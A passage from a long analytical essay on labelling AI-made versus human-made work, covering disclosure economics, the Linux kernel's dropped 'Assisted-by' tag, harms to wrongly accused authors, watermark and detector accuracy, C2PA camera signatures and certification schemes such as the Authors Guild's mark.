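If this happened in practice, human makers would mark their work because it was profitable, and governments would not need to require AI labels. The court that struck down Vermont's milk labelling requirement expected the same kind of voluntary disclosure.

A missing mark is a reliable sign of AI only if certifying human work is cheap. Suppose readers would pay €10 for a novel they know is human-written and €6 for one they know is AI-written. If AI writes half of all novels and nobody marks anything, an unmarked novel sells for €8, so a mark of human authorship is worth €2 a copy. A €300 certificate costs €3 a copy for an author who sells 100 copies and three cents a copy for one who sells 10,000, so only the more successful author buys it. Readers who take a missing mark as a sign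 of AI will then mistake the work of human authors with small audiences for AI writing.

As AI spreads, more authors should find the mark worth buying. If AI writes nine tenths of all novels, an unmarked novel sells for €6.40 and a mark is worth €3.60, so the beginner would now buy one. This is a better argument for the reverse default than the claim that labels should mark exceptions, because it explains why human makers would adopt the marks voluntarily.

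However, the theory also assumes that sellers can't get away with lying. If AI publishers can use the same mark without being caught, they will, because they want the higher price too, and readers will then stop paying extra for marked work.

Buyers must also care about the difference and notice when a mark is missing. If they would pay €10 for a human-written novel and €9.80 for an AI-written one, few authors will pay for a certificate. In the experiments with human-made credits, the works that carried them benefited little, so the premium may be small in many markets.

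These failures don't automatically justify compulsory AI labels. If buyers don't care how a work was made, an AI label is of little use to them either. The case for compulsion is better where buyers do care but proving human origin is expensive, since it costs an AI publisher far less to admit to using AI than it costs a human maker to prove they didn't.

### Who pays for food labels

American food labels sometimes mark the conventional product and sometimes the alternative to it. Most organic farmers pay a certifier, keep detailed records and accept regular inspections, while conventional producers need no mark to show that their food isn't organic. Companies that want the Non-GMO Project's butterfly logo also pay for outside checks. But since 2022, federal law has required many foods made from genetically modified crops to carry a "bioengineered" notice, which can be text, a symbol or a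 digital link.

Organic producers accept the larger burden because shoppers pay more for their food. Even so, it can seem unfair that a farmer who avoids synthetic pesticides has to pay to prove it, while one who sprays them doesn't have to mention it. The US government has at times refunded part of the certification fee, which keeps the label on the exception, organic food, but moves some of the cost to taxpayers.

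Genetic modification, like AI authorship but unlike gluten, can be hard to detect in the finished product. Refined sugar from a modified beet is practically identical to other sugar, so a claim about its origin has to rest on records from the farm and factory. A novelist working alone has much less paperwork than a sugar company to support such a claim.

In July 2016, Vermont became the first state to require labels on genetically modified food, though Congress overrode the law within weeks. Many opponents of labelling had expected the labels to frighten shoppers. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared attitudes in Vermont with those in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. Opposition to genetically modified food fell by about 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. One explanation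 is that labels make people feel more in control because they can avoid the product if they wish.

Adalja and colleagues studied purchases rather than attitudes in *GMO and Non-GMO Labeling Effects* (2023). They found that public debate over the state laws increased demand for products with voluntary non-GMO labels, and concluded that those labels may already have given shoppers the information they needed. Opponents of the compulsory label therefore overestimated its harm, and supporters may have overestimated its benefits.

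The Vermont attitude result suggests that routine disclosure can reduce suspicion. That is some reassurance for people who make AI-assisted work, but the result may not apply to their work. Vermont's label appeared on many familiar foods that people had eaten for years without noticing any harm. Readers can learn from an AI label on a novel that the author they imagined doesn't exist, and getting used to the label won't change that for those who wanted a human author.

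### A model of creators who can hide their AI use

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, study who gains when a platform such as YouTube makes creators label AI work. In their mathematical model, each creator produces one work and chooses between using no AI, using AI openly and using AI secretly. The model has these variables:

- *v* is the quality of AI-made work, where human-made work has a quality of 1.
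- *c* is the cost of making a work without AI, and *δc* is the lower cost of making it with AI.
- *r* is the platform's share of the revenue.
- *f* is the fraction of its value that a work keeps once viewers know AI made it. It varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, and might be low for a diarist and high for someone who makes wallpaper patterns.
- *β* is the chance that the platform's detector classifies a work correctly.
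- *k* is the fraction of the remaining value that a work keeps if the detector exposes hidden AI use.
- *p* is the penalty for hiding it.

Under a disclosure rule, the creator can expect the following profits.

| Choice | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 − *r* − *c* |
| Disclosed AI | (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* |
| Concealed AI | (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* |

A creator who discloses AI use always loses some value because viewers dislike AI. A creator who conceals it keeps the full value if the detector misses the work, but loses more than the discloser if the detector catches it. Without the disclosure rule, the platform still labels any AI work it detects, but the creator faces no penalty or extra loss of trust.

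Wu and colleagues use *r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8 in their diagrams. Suppose also that AI halves production costs (*δ* = 0.5) and is as good as human work (*v* = 1), and that an AI label would halve the value of a particular creator's work. Without a disclosure rule, the creator's AI work earns 0.7 on average, compared with 1 for human work. The creator gets 0.21 less revenue by using AI but saves 0.25 in costs, and so switches to AI. The platform loses 0.09 because it gets a share of the revenue but none of the savings.

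If a disclosure rule carries a large enough penalty, a creator who uses AI has to say so, and the work earns only 0.5. Using AI would then reduce the creator's share by 0.35, which is more than it saves, so the creator keeps working without it. The platform wants the rule because it discourages AI use that saves creators money but reduces revenue.

As AI gets better, creators' behaviour under the rule goes through three phases. At first, some creators use no AI and the rest disclose that they do, because the platform sets the penalty high enough to deter all concealment. Later, some creators conceal their AI use, and the platform tolerates this because a harsher penalty would drive away valuable work. Finally, nobody works without AI, and the platform drops the penalty. With the numbers above, the second phase begins when AI work is about 1.3 times as good as human work, and the third when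 it is about 1.9 times as good.

| AI quality | No AI | Concealed AI | Disclosed AI | Platform profit with the rule | Platform profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.281 | 0.268 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 21% | 47% | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0.392 | 0.420 |

Requiring labels on AI work raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. If AI work is poor enough, nobody uses it, so there is nothing to label. If it is excellent, labels reduce the value of work the platform wants to earn more from. If AI saves creators little money, few of them switch to it when the platform would rather they didn't. If the savings are very large, most creators will use AI despite the label, so the requirement mainly lowers their revenue.

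"Optimal" in the paper's title therefore means most profitable for the platform, which may not be best for viewers or fairest to creators. The rule always lowers creators' total profit. At an AI quality of 1, that total falls from 0.274 to 0.245, about 11%, while the platform's profit rises by about 5%. Creators who use AI earn less, and those who never used it earn the same as before.

That last result comes from the model's assumption that a human creator's revenue doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Human creators in the model therefore gain nothing when AI labels make unlabelled work more credible or drive viewers away from AI-made work. The experiments on implied authenticity suggest that human creators do gain a little credibility. The model also assumes that they can clear themselves for free if the detector wrongly flags their work. With a detector that is right 60% of the time,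 40% of human creators would have to appeal, and even short appeals would add up to a large cost.

The model has no marks for human-made work either. Adding them would give creators another choice, whose profit would depend on the price of the mark, how much more viewers value marked work, and how many AI users claim the mark falsely. Without that choice, the model can show how an AI labelling rule shifts costs from a platform to its creators, but not whether labelling AI work is cheaper than marking human work.

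### Why open-source reviewers want to know

Open-source software projects have a different reason to require disclosure. AI has made contributions much easier to write, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to read each one before accepting it. When contributors don't disclose that they used AI, the maintainer has to work out whether anyone understood the code.

Contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must now disclose AI use. They must name the tool and state how much it helped, according to mefengl's *Ghostty Project's AI Usage Policy*. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, introduced the rule because too many submissions looked fine but proved flawed when reviewed. The original proposal, quoted in freetonik's *GitHub Discussion on Requiring AI Tool Disclosure for Code Contributions*, called disclosure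 "a common courtesy" and blamed inexperienced people who couldn't adequately review what their tools generated.

Ghostty's *AI POLICY* requires disclosure only from outside contributors. It exempts maintainers because they have already shown good judgment, and threatens to put people who submit careless AI work on a public list. Hashimoto, posting as mitchellh (2026), wrote that maintainers use AI daily and that the policy is not "an anti-AI stance". The exemption makes sense if disclosure is meant to help reviewers decide how closely to check a stranger's work, but not if it is meant to tell Ghostty's users who wrote the program.

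A defender of GHC's draft policy compared disclosing AI use to saying where copied code came from, which programmers considered good manners long before language models. Knowing the origin helps a reviewer judge where the ideas came from and how much effort went into them. The defender also pointed out that the policy would stop reviewers from rejecting a patch merely because AI generated it. Pigweed's *AI usage* (2026) sets similar terms for Google's benchmark library. Contributors may use AI, but they must disclose it fully and be able to defend the result themselves.

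The Linux kernel ran the largest test of a rule that labels for AI help must give the model's name and version, and dropped the rule within a year. The kernel's policy shipped with Linux 7.0 and also required a person to take responsibility for every patch, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) explains. The model details went in an "Assisted-by" tag. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for collecting them. Developers could find the affected code if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet didn't know whether the details would ever prove useful for either purpose.

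In July 2026 Layton proposed deleting the requirement because compliance was patchy and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was a signal for how to review a patch. If contributors lied about it, he added, "that's on them". Layton asked whether the signal meant reviewers should give a patch extra review or ignore it.

If a tag leads to a slower and more suspicious review, an honest contributor is worse off for disclosing, while one who says nothing gets the ordinary treatment. Vlastimil Babka, another kernel developer, argued that maintainers can't enforce a disclosure rule, because a contributor can deny using AI and there is no definite proof. The people who disclose therefore suffer, and "obviously they won't" keep doing it. Much the same situation arises in the model by Wu and colleagues when detection is poor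 and there is no real penalty. Moritz had the same fear about GHC's policy.

Laurent Pinchart replied that hiding AI use also has a downside, because contributors lose maintainers' trust if they are found out. This is a good argument for people who contribute for years and depend on their reputation, but it is less convincing for someone who sends a single patch, and reviewers know least about these contributors.

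By October the figures supported the critics' case. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the development of Linux 7.3, or about 10%, had the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If 90% of the changes had AI help, a change without the tag would still have an 89% chance of having had it. David Hildenbrand (2026) had already said that he couldn't tell from a missing tag whether a contributor had used AI, or from a tag how they had used it.

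Some Linux kernel contributors didn't know they had to tag AI-assisted patches, and others deliberately ignored the rule, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). At least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting patches. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI and worried that a compulsory tag could scare them away from the tools. On 8 October, a summit of about 30 kernel developers agreed to drop the requirement. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page still had instructions to add the tag in September, but the current version doesn't mention it.

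One developer at the summit, Thomas Gleixner, half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Another, Arnd Bergmann, said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. This tag would reverse the default by marking work made without AI, and it would reward contributors for disclosure, whereas the old tag punished them for it. But a contributor who wanted a maintainer's attention could add the tag falsely, and maintainers would be no better able than before to prove that AI had helped.

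Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches, even without the tag, and the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, according to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). A cover letter has room to explain that AI wrote the tests but not the fix, which is more useful to a reviewer than a bare tag. LPAR complains that without a tag in the permanent record, nobody can easily tell whether AI introduced a defect found later. Dropping the tag therefore helps contributors and perhaps today's reviewers, but makes work harder for future maintainers.

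Reviewers still have a heavy workload. In November 2026 the kernel reviewer Lorenzo Stoakes stepped back from memory management work, complaining of the time wasted on careless AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Better labels might have helped him sort them, but would not have reduced the number of patches. The kernel project is trying to reduce the work of reviewing by having several AI models check each patch, as Posch (2026) describes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. If that works, reviewers will have less need to know whether AI wrote the code, and the case for making contributors disclose it will be weaker.

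### Disabled and wrongly accused authors

Programmers who disclose AI use risk a slower review. Authors can lose readers, contracts and invitations. Sometimes other people attach the label for them. In *All Art Is Human Art, Part 3*, Talena Winters argues that involuntary AI labels hurt both authors who use AI and those who don't.

Winters, a novelist and songwriter with ADHD, used AI to organise earlier essays when "brain fog" made it too hard to do alone. On this view, AI can help some disabled writers as a wheelchair helps someone who can't walk, and nobody should have to announce that they use it. Winters quotes Nicole Kimber, who runs a website for chronically ill people and argues that compulsory disclosure makes disabled authors choose between revealing private medical information to justify their use of AI and staying silent at the risk of harassment.

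An AI label doesn't by itself reveal a disability, since most people who use AI have no medical reason for it. But when organisers or publishers exclude everyone who uses AI, an author who wants an exception has to explain why. Winters describes a romance book event in London that banned any AI use by its authors and encouraged people to report suspects. The definition of "AI-made" matters in such cases, because a label reserved for work where AI made most of the important decisions would not apply to the work of an author who used it to arrange their own ideas.

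If human-made work carried the label instead, disabled authors who use AI would not have to disclose it. This advantage is real but limited, because if readers came to expect the label, they would treat these authors' unlabelled books as AI-made, even those in which AI did very little. A strict label that forbids any AI use would also exclude people who can't comfortably write without it.

AI detectors can also harm authors who never used AI. Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers run a detector on any text of more than 100 words. Winters notes that readers may take a score of 80% to mean that a chatbot wrote most of the text, whatever the score measures. Winters cites a 2023 Stanford study in which detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the work by people who spoke English as a second language. Detectors have changed since then, and Winters' evidence that they also single out neurodivergent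 writers is mostly anecdotal. But even a low error rate is serious, because one accusation can end a book contract.

In another of Winters' cases, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter insisted that AI had made an author's character art, although the author could prove otherwise. A support worker told the author to declare AI use and then explain in the disclosure box that a person had made the pictures. After much distress and wasted time, someone more senior removed the flag.

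Winters' argument is stronger against labels that platforms impose on work they suspect is AI-made than against a duty to be honest about one's own work. Winters accepts AI labels on campaign pictures that could trick backers into paying for products that don't exist. Winters objects to labelling an ordinary novel or song on the grounds that nobody is harmed if the author stays silent, but readers who want a human author would dispute that.

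It is easier to decide who should pay for correcting wrongful labels, because cost, cause and benefit mostly point to the platform. A platform that labels a work without the maker's consent creates the need for any correction and gains from appearing to keep its site honest. It can also check the evidence for its decision more cheaply than the maker can prove that no AI was involved. The platform should therefore have to justify the label, pay for the appeal and take the label down while it checks.

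## Whether AI origin or human origin can be proved

One piece of evidence that AI made the work can be enough for a platform to justify an AI label. If someone finds a watermark in chapter 12 of a novel, a model probably wrote part of that chapter, regardless of who wrote the rest. It is much harder to prove that the author used no AI, because that claim covers every chapter, every draft and perhaps every conversation about the plot, and finding no watermark in the book doesn't prove that a model wrote none of it.

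Human origin is hard to prove, though photographs are a partial exception because a camera can record that it took a picture. Writers, composers and programmers have no equivalent device, so labels saying their work is human-made depend mostly on their promises.

### Marks that generators leave

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing from several reasonable candidates. To watermark the text, the provider uses a secret key to favour some candidates at each step. Readers notice nothing odd, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Google's SynthID watermarks text by selecting tokens in a pattern, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025).

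If a watermark's key favours half of all tokens, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 favoured ones by chance. A watermarked model that picks favoured tokens 65% of the time will use about 130. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary passages of that length would reach 130. If someone then rewords half of the model's passage, the count falls to about 115, which ordinary writing reaches about 2% of the time. That is far too often to accuse anyone. Short texts cause a similar problem. A watermarked sentence of 20 tokens has about 13 favoured ones, but 13% of ordinary sentences of that length have at least 13.

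A text watermark also depends on the provider adding it. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Google watermarked text and Anthropic did not. OpenAI had developed a method but was still looking at alternatives, because it worried about tampering and about stigmatising people who don't write English as their first language. Since then the EU's marking duty has taken effect, and the newsletter The Deep View reports that Anthropic now watermarks text and files from all models released after 2 August 2026. But anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

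Signed metadata is easier to read than a watermark but also easier to lose. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* (2026), an article on a photography site, describes many tools and tutorials for deleting this metadata before uploading.

A surviving mark is good evidence that a generator was used on the file, but a missing mark is hardly evidence of anything. Even a surviving mark may not show how much the generator was used, as photographers discovered when Instagram labelled their retouched pictures.

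### How often platforms find the marks

For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%).

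These figures were an improvement on Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, when the same platforms labelled 169 of the 516 AI-made posts it published, or 33%. Every platform except Instagram did better in the second audit.

Many labels were missing because companies did not read each other's metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, so the technology can work when the generator and the platform use the same standard.

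The audits tested fairly easy cases, because all three generators came from companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can pick a generator that leaves no mark, or remove the mark before posting. Meta's new policy is to stop recommending realistic AI posts that lack labels. Given Instagram's poor result, the policy will miss most of these posts unless Meta's detection has improved a great deal since March.

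### A detector from every provider

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, argue that a generator should be offered to the public only with a reliable detector for its output. Only the company that builds a generator can add a watermark to it. The company can also keep a private log of everything the system produces, which a detector can search for a match, much as a plagiarism checker does. This method needs no hidden pattern in the text, so it could catch passages too short to watermark. However, the company has to store what all its customers generate, and heavy rewording can still defeat the search.

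Providers have their own reason to build detectors. Training a model indiscriminately on its own output makes it worse, so developers want to be able to recognise that output. But competition can discourage them from releasing a detector. Knott and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI withheld an internal tool that was 99.9% effective on long enough ChatGPT texts, partly because nearly 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had such a tool and a rival did not. If the report is right, a rule that binds every company would remove that reason for withholding detectors.

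The EU and California now require AI companies to offer detection tools. California's rule requires a free tool for images, video and audio, but not for text, according to the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that Meta and TikTok were among the companies that introduced detectors in the months around the deadline. Early results are poor. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS ran a test in August 2026, described in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

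Even a perfect detector of this type could identify only the output of its own provider's models. Google's tool can confirm that Google's model made a picture, but a negative result doesn't rule out other generators. Proving that no AI made the picture would require a negative result from every provider, including those that have no detector.

### Error rates of text detectors

Other detectors look for statistical patterns in the text itself. They need no watermark or log, so they also work on output from providers that refuse to cooperate. Each detector scores a text, and its user chooses a threshold above which the text counts as AI-made. A higher threshold protects more human writers from false accusations but lets more AI text through.

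Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, CVs and reviews. They also had four AI models write a matching version of each passage. They counted the detectors' errors at a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
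|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa misses few AI-made texts only because it labels nearly everything AI-made. GPTZero's low false positive rate would still mean about 71 false accusations among 10,000 human writers. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 1,992 human texts, but its true false positive rate is probably above zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

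The detectors did worse on passages of fewer than 50 words, where Pangram wrongly flagged as AI up to 2.5% of human writing in some genres and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

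Newer tests confirm that good detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of Pangram with general-purpose AI models that were given only a text and a prompt to identify who wrote it. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the results are at least as favorable to its competitors.

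#### New models and mixed texts

A detector's accuracy can fall sharply when a new AI model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 scientific abstracts from 2009–2018 and had 23 AI model versions rewrite them. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one. The detectors still worked well on most new models, but they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors.

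Using more detectors reduced the number of missed AI rewrites but increased the number of human abstracts wrongly flagged. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, each trained to detect a different model. Together, the detectors caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, although each detector alone flagged about 1%. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

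Nakajima and Mizuno also tested a version of Pangram that its maker has since retired. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, so a flag is strong evidence for an AI label. Passing the test is weaker evidence for a human-made mark, because the miss rate for AI rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. If half of a journal's submissions were AI rewrites, about 6% of the abstracts Pangram cleared would be AI-written at the lower rate and about 44% at the higher. An editor can't tell which figure applies without knowing which model the authors used.

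Conferences already act on detector results. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track (18.4%) after screening them with Pangram, according to Nakajima and Mizuno.

AI rewrites are harder to detect than fully generated text, partly because a person supplied the content. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who had its ideas, a distinction close to the decision line. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote the prose 96.5% of the time when AI had supplied both prose and ideas, but 81.2% of the time when AI had worded a person's ideas, though some of those texts had very light edits. Fable also recognised AI's ideas in 98% of texts that people had written in their own words, compared with 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. This ability is new and differs greatly between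 models, but it could eventually help with works such as the translated essay.

Detectors are currently least reliable at distinguishing light AI editing from heavier AI use, which is where most rules draw their lines. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero often flagged human abstracts that AI had only lightly edited. The two detectors flagged no original abstracts from 2013–2015 but between 9% and 15% of recent ones, though some of those flags may be correct because AI may have helped with the abstracts. Both detectors can also return a verdict of "mixed", and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false accusations rise sharply if the user counts "mixed" as AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A human-made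 mark that permits grammar checks but not rewriting depends on the same distinction.

### Mosseri's proposal to fingerprint real media

In December 2025 Instagram's Adam Mosseri wrote that he and a growing number of other people believe it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to TechRadar's *AI Slop won in 2025*. He said platforms could not rely on spotting fakes because AI would soon imitate any style, including the imperfect look that people now take as a sign of authenticity.

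The best argument for Mosseri's proposal is that a news photographer wants to keep a signature showing where a picture came from, while someone passing off an AI picture as real wants to remove its mark. There are also far fewer camera makers than people who can run or modify an image generator. The plan would still work if the makers of half the world's generators refused to cooperate, as long as nobody could forge the cameras' signatures.

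Free software can rewrite ordinary camera metadata, such as the lens and exposure settings, in seconds, although TechRadar expects it to be hard to fake. A reliable fingerprint therefore needs a digital signature, such as the one a camera can add under the C2PA standard.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in the camera and issues a certificate that lets anyone check the camera's signatures.
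2. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the picture changes. It signs the hash together with details such as the time and the camera model.
3. If the photographer edits the picture, a compatible program adds a signed entry that lists the changes and refers back to the original.
4. A website or app recomputes the hash and checks the signatures. If someone has altered the file without recording it, the check fails.

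A valid signature proves that a picture came from a camera with the signing key and that any changes since then have been recorded. It can't prove that the scene was real, because someone could photograph an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and the camera would still produce a valid signature.

Editing is a more common problem. If the photographer edits the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the provenance record is broken and can no longer prove where a real photograph came from. If the program does support it, the record may show that a generative tool removed something, but the viewer still has to decide whether that was a trivial detail, such as a speck of dust, or something important, such as a witness.

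The largest gap is that most pictures have no signed record of their capture. Fstoppers therefore accepts that a missing signature means unverified rather than fake. A viewer who treated unsigned pictures as AI-made would reject nearly every photograph taken so far. California's rule for new cameras and phones from 2028 will help, but people keep old devices for years. *Reality is losing the deepfake war*, a podcast from The Verge, describes the C2PA standard as a photography tool that too few companies have adopted, and only half-heartedly. Instagram has no "made with a camera" label to reward photographers who use the standard.

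Mosseri also mentioned a much older check, looking at who posted something and what else they have published. TechRadar's writer trusts one bird photographer after seeing hundreds of his pictures over several years. This evidence works for any medium, but it can't help newcomers who have published little.

### Why text, music and code are different

The origin of a novel is harder to prove than that of a photograph, because a novel has no moment of capture like the one when light reaches a camera's sensor. A keyboard could digitally sign every keystroke, but that would prove only that someone typed the words, and they might have copied them from a chatbot. A retyped paragraph looks the same as an original one, whereas a photograph of a monitor can show traces such as glare.

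A microphone could digitally sign a recording, but the sound might come from a loudspeaker playing AI vocals. Even a real singer may be performing a melody that AI composed, and a finished song usually combines many takes and edits. For code, a project's change history shows when each line was added and under whose name, but not who thought of it.

Makers can offer evidence of their process, such as notes, sketches and early drafts. Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* points out that copyright is assessed on the finished work, so requiring proof that a human made it would mean auditing how people create. It also raises the possibility that artists will start adding imperfections on purpose, as some writers already do with typos. That would not work for long, because AI can add typos too.

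Drafts are better evidence than typos, though AI can produce drafts too. In the comments on an article by Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, the developer of the tool WritersLogic observed that writers expect to rely on their drafts but revisions are easy to fake. The tool records patterns in how a text develops over time. This makes cheating more laborious but not impossible, since a cheat would have to imitate months of hesitant work instead of pasting in a chapter.

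AI models may provide another form of evidence by recognising who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews. They present this as a threat to anonymity, but a similar test might help a novelist accused of using AI by showing that the book reads like their earlier work. That result would not rule out a skilful AI imitation. The test also would not help unknown writers, who need it most, since Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by such writers.

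### The Authors Guild's mark

The Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organisation to offer a human-made mark, opened its scheme to members in January 2025 and to everyone in March 2026. Under its *Human Authored FAQ*, people must have written all but a tiny amount of a book's text.

Under the Guild's rules, authors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar word by word, suggest a title and compile an index. They may also use it to brainstorm and outline, but only at a very high level. An author who has AI rewrite whole sentences loses the right to the mark. Using AI to develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if none of the AI's words remain in the text, and so does putting the mark on an AI-generated cover. The Guild's definition covers only the text, but its guidance also covers who made the important decisions.

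The Authors Guild verifies the author's identity but does not examine the manuscript. The author signs a licence agreement promising that the book qualifies. Certification is free for members and costs others $10 a title. Each book gets a number in a public database, so readers can check whether a logo is genuine. An author who lies breaks the contract and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also be liable for consumer fraud. By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

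Friedman, a member of the Guild, objected that certification without independent verification is "not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who understate their AI use or don't realise that it breaks the rules. From conversations with small presses, she guesses that a quarter to a half of nonfiction books now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She sees no evidence that readers pay more for certified books, which fits the weak effects of human credits in experiments. She also thinks that having to signal that one is human may look like weakness.

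Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that no detector was accurate enough yet, but the Guild might adopt one later and raise its fees. In her experience, most authors are honest, and few would risk damages of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a logo that nobody requires them to use. Publishers also rely on such promises. Authors routinely guarantee that a book is original, and nobody checks before signing the contract.

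The comparison with publishing contracts helps the Guild less than it appears to. If an author copies someone else's novel, the victim can recognise the passages and prove it by comparing the two books, but nobody holds an original to compare with an AI-written chapter. A court could perhaps order the author to hand over chat records, but someone would first need enough suspicion and money to sue. Rasenberger puts the cost of a lawsuit at six figures or more. Even a $10 fee on all 5,000 titles would have raised only $50,000, which would not cover one lawsuit.

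The Authors Guild's restrictions are more useful against mass production. The Guild lets an author put the mark on no more than ten titles a year unless it gives special permission. Without that permission, the romance author Coral Hart, who produced more than 200 AI-generated novels in a year, could not have put the mark on most of them even if she had lied about using AI.

Rasenberger's doubts about detectors are partly out of date. Pangram almost never flags human writing as AI-written, and a manuscript is long enough to test well, so the Guild could probably screen out many books that AI wrote from start to finish. Checking an 80,000-word novel would cost about $40 at the standard price that Desai and colleagues give for Pangram, four times the Guild's fee. A general-purpose model might do it for about $3. But neither could reliably detect a few dozen sentences rewritten by AI.

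The Guild would prefer labels on AI-made books and has lobbied for them since 2023. It offers its mark in the meantime because Congress has not acted and Amazon, which requires publishers to declare AI content, keeps their answers private.

### Other human-made marks

Britain's Society of Authors launched its scheme at the London Book Fair in March 2026. By September, more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books, according to *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026). The society hopes to include illustrated works and, later, authors who aren't members. At The Book (and Bird) Room, a defender of the Writers' Union of Canada's new scheme complains that critics demand absolute proof, and that some people now run other writers' prize-winning work through detectors, hoping to show that they used AI. Another scheme, Books By People, works with publishers as well as authors to certify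 books, according to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*.

In April 2026, Jess Weatherbed counted at least 12 competing marks for work made without AI in The Verge's *Really, you made this without AI?*. The marks differ greatly in what someone would have to do to get one dishonestly.

| How the scheme checks | Example | What a cheat has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Made by Human, Not by AI | Download the badge |
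| Signed promise and identity check | Authors Guild | Lie in a contract under their own name |
| AI detector | Verify My Writing | Use a model or rewriting tool that the detector misses |
| Person examines drafts or sketches | Most of the services Weatherbed checked | Produce convincing fake drafts |

Not by AI lets makers use its badges if people did at least 90% of the work, but it doesn't check. According to *Excuse Me, Is There AI in That?*, it has claimed that 264,000 web pages use its badge. That is far more than the number of certified books, so the easiest mark to get is also the most common and the least informative. Verify My Writing runs text through Pangram and awards a seal to anything that scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing, so the seal is only as reliable as Pangram's detection.

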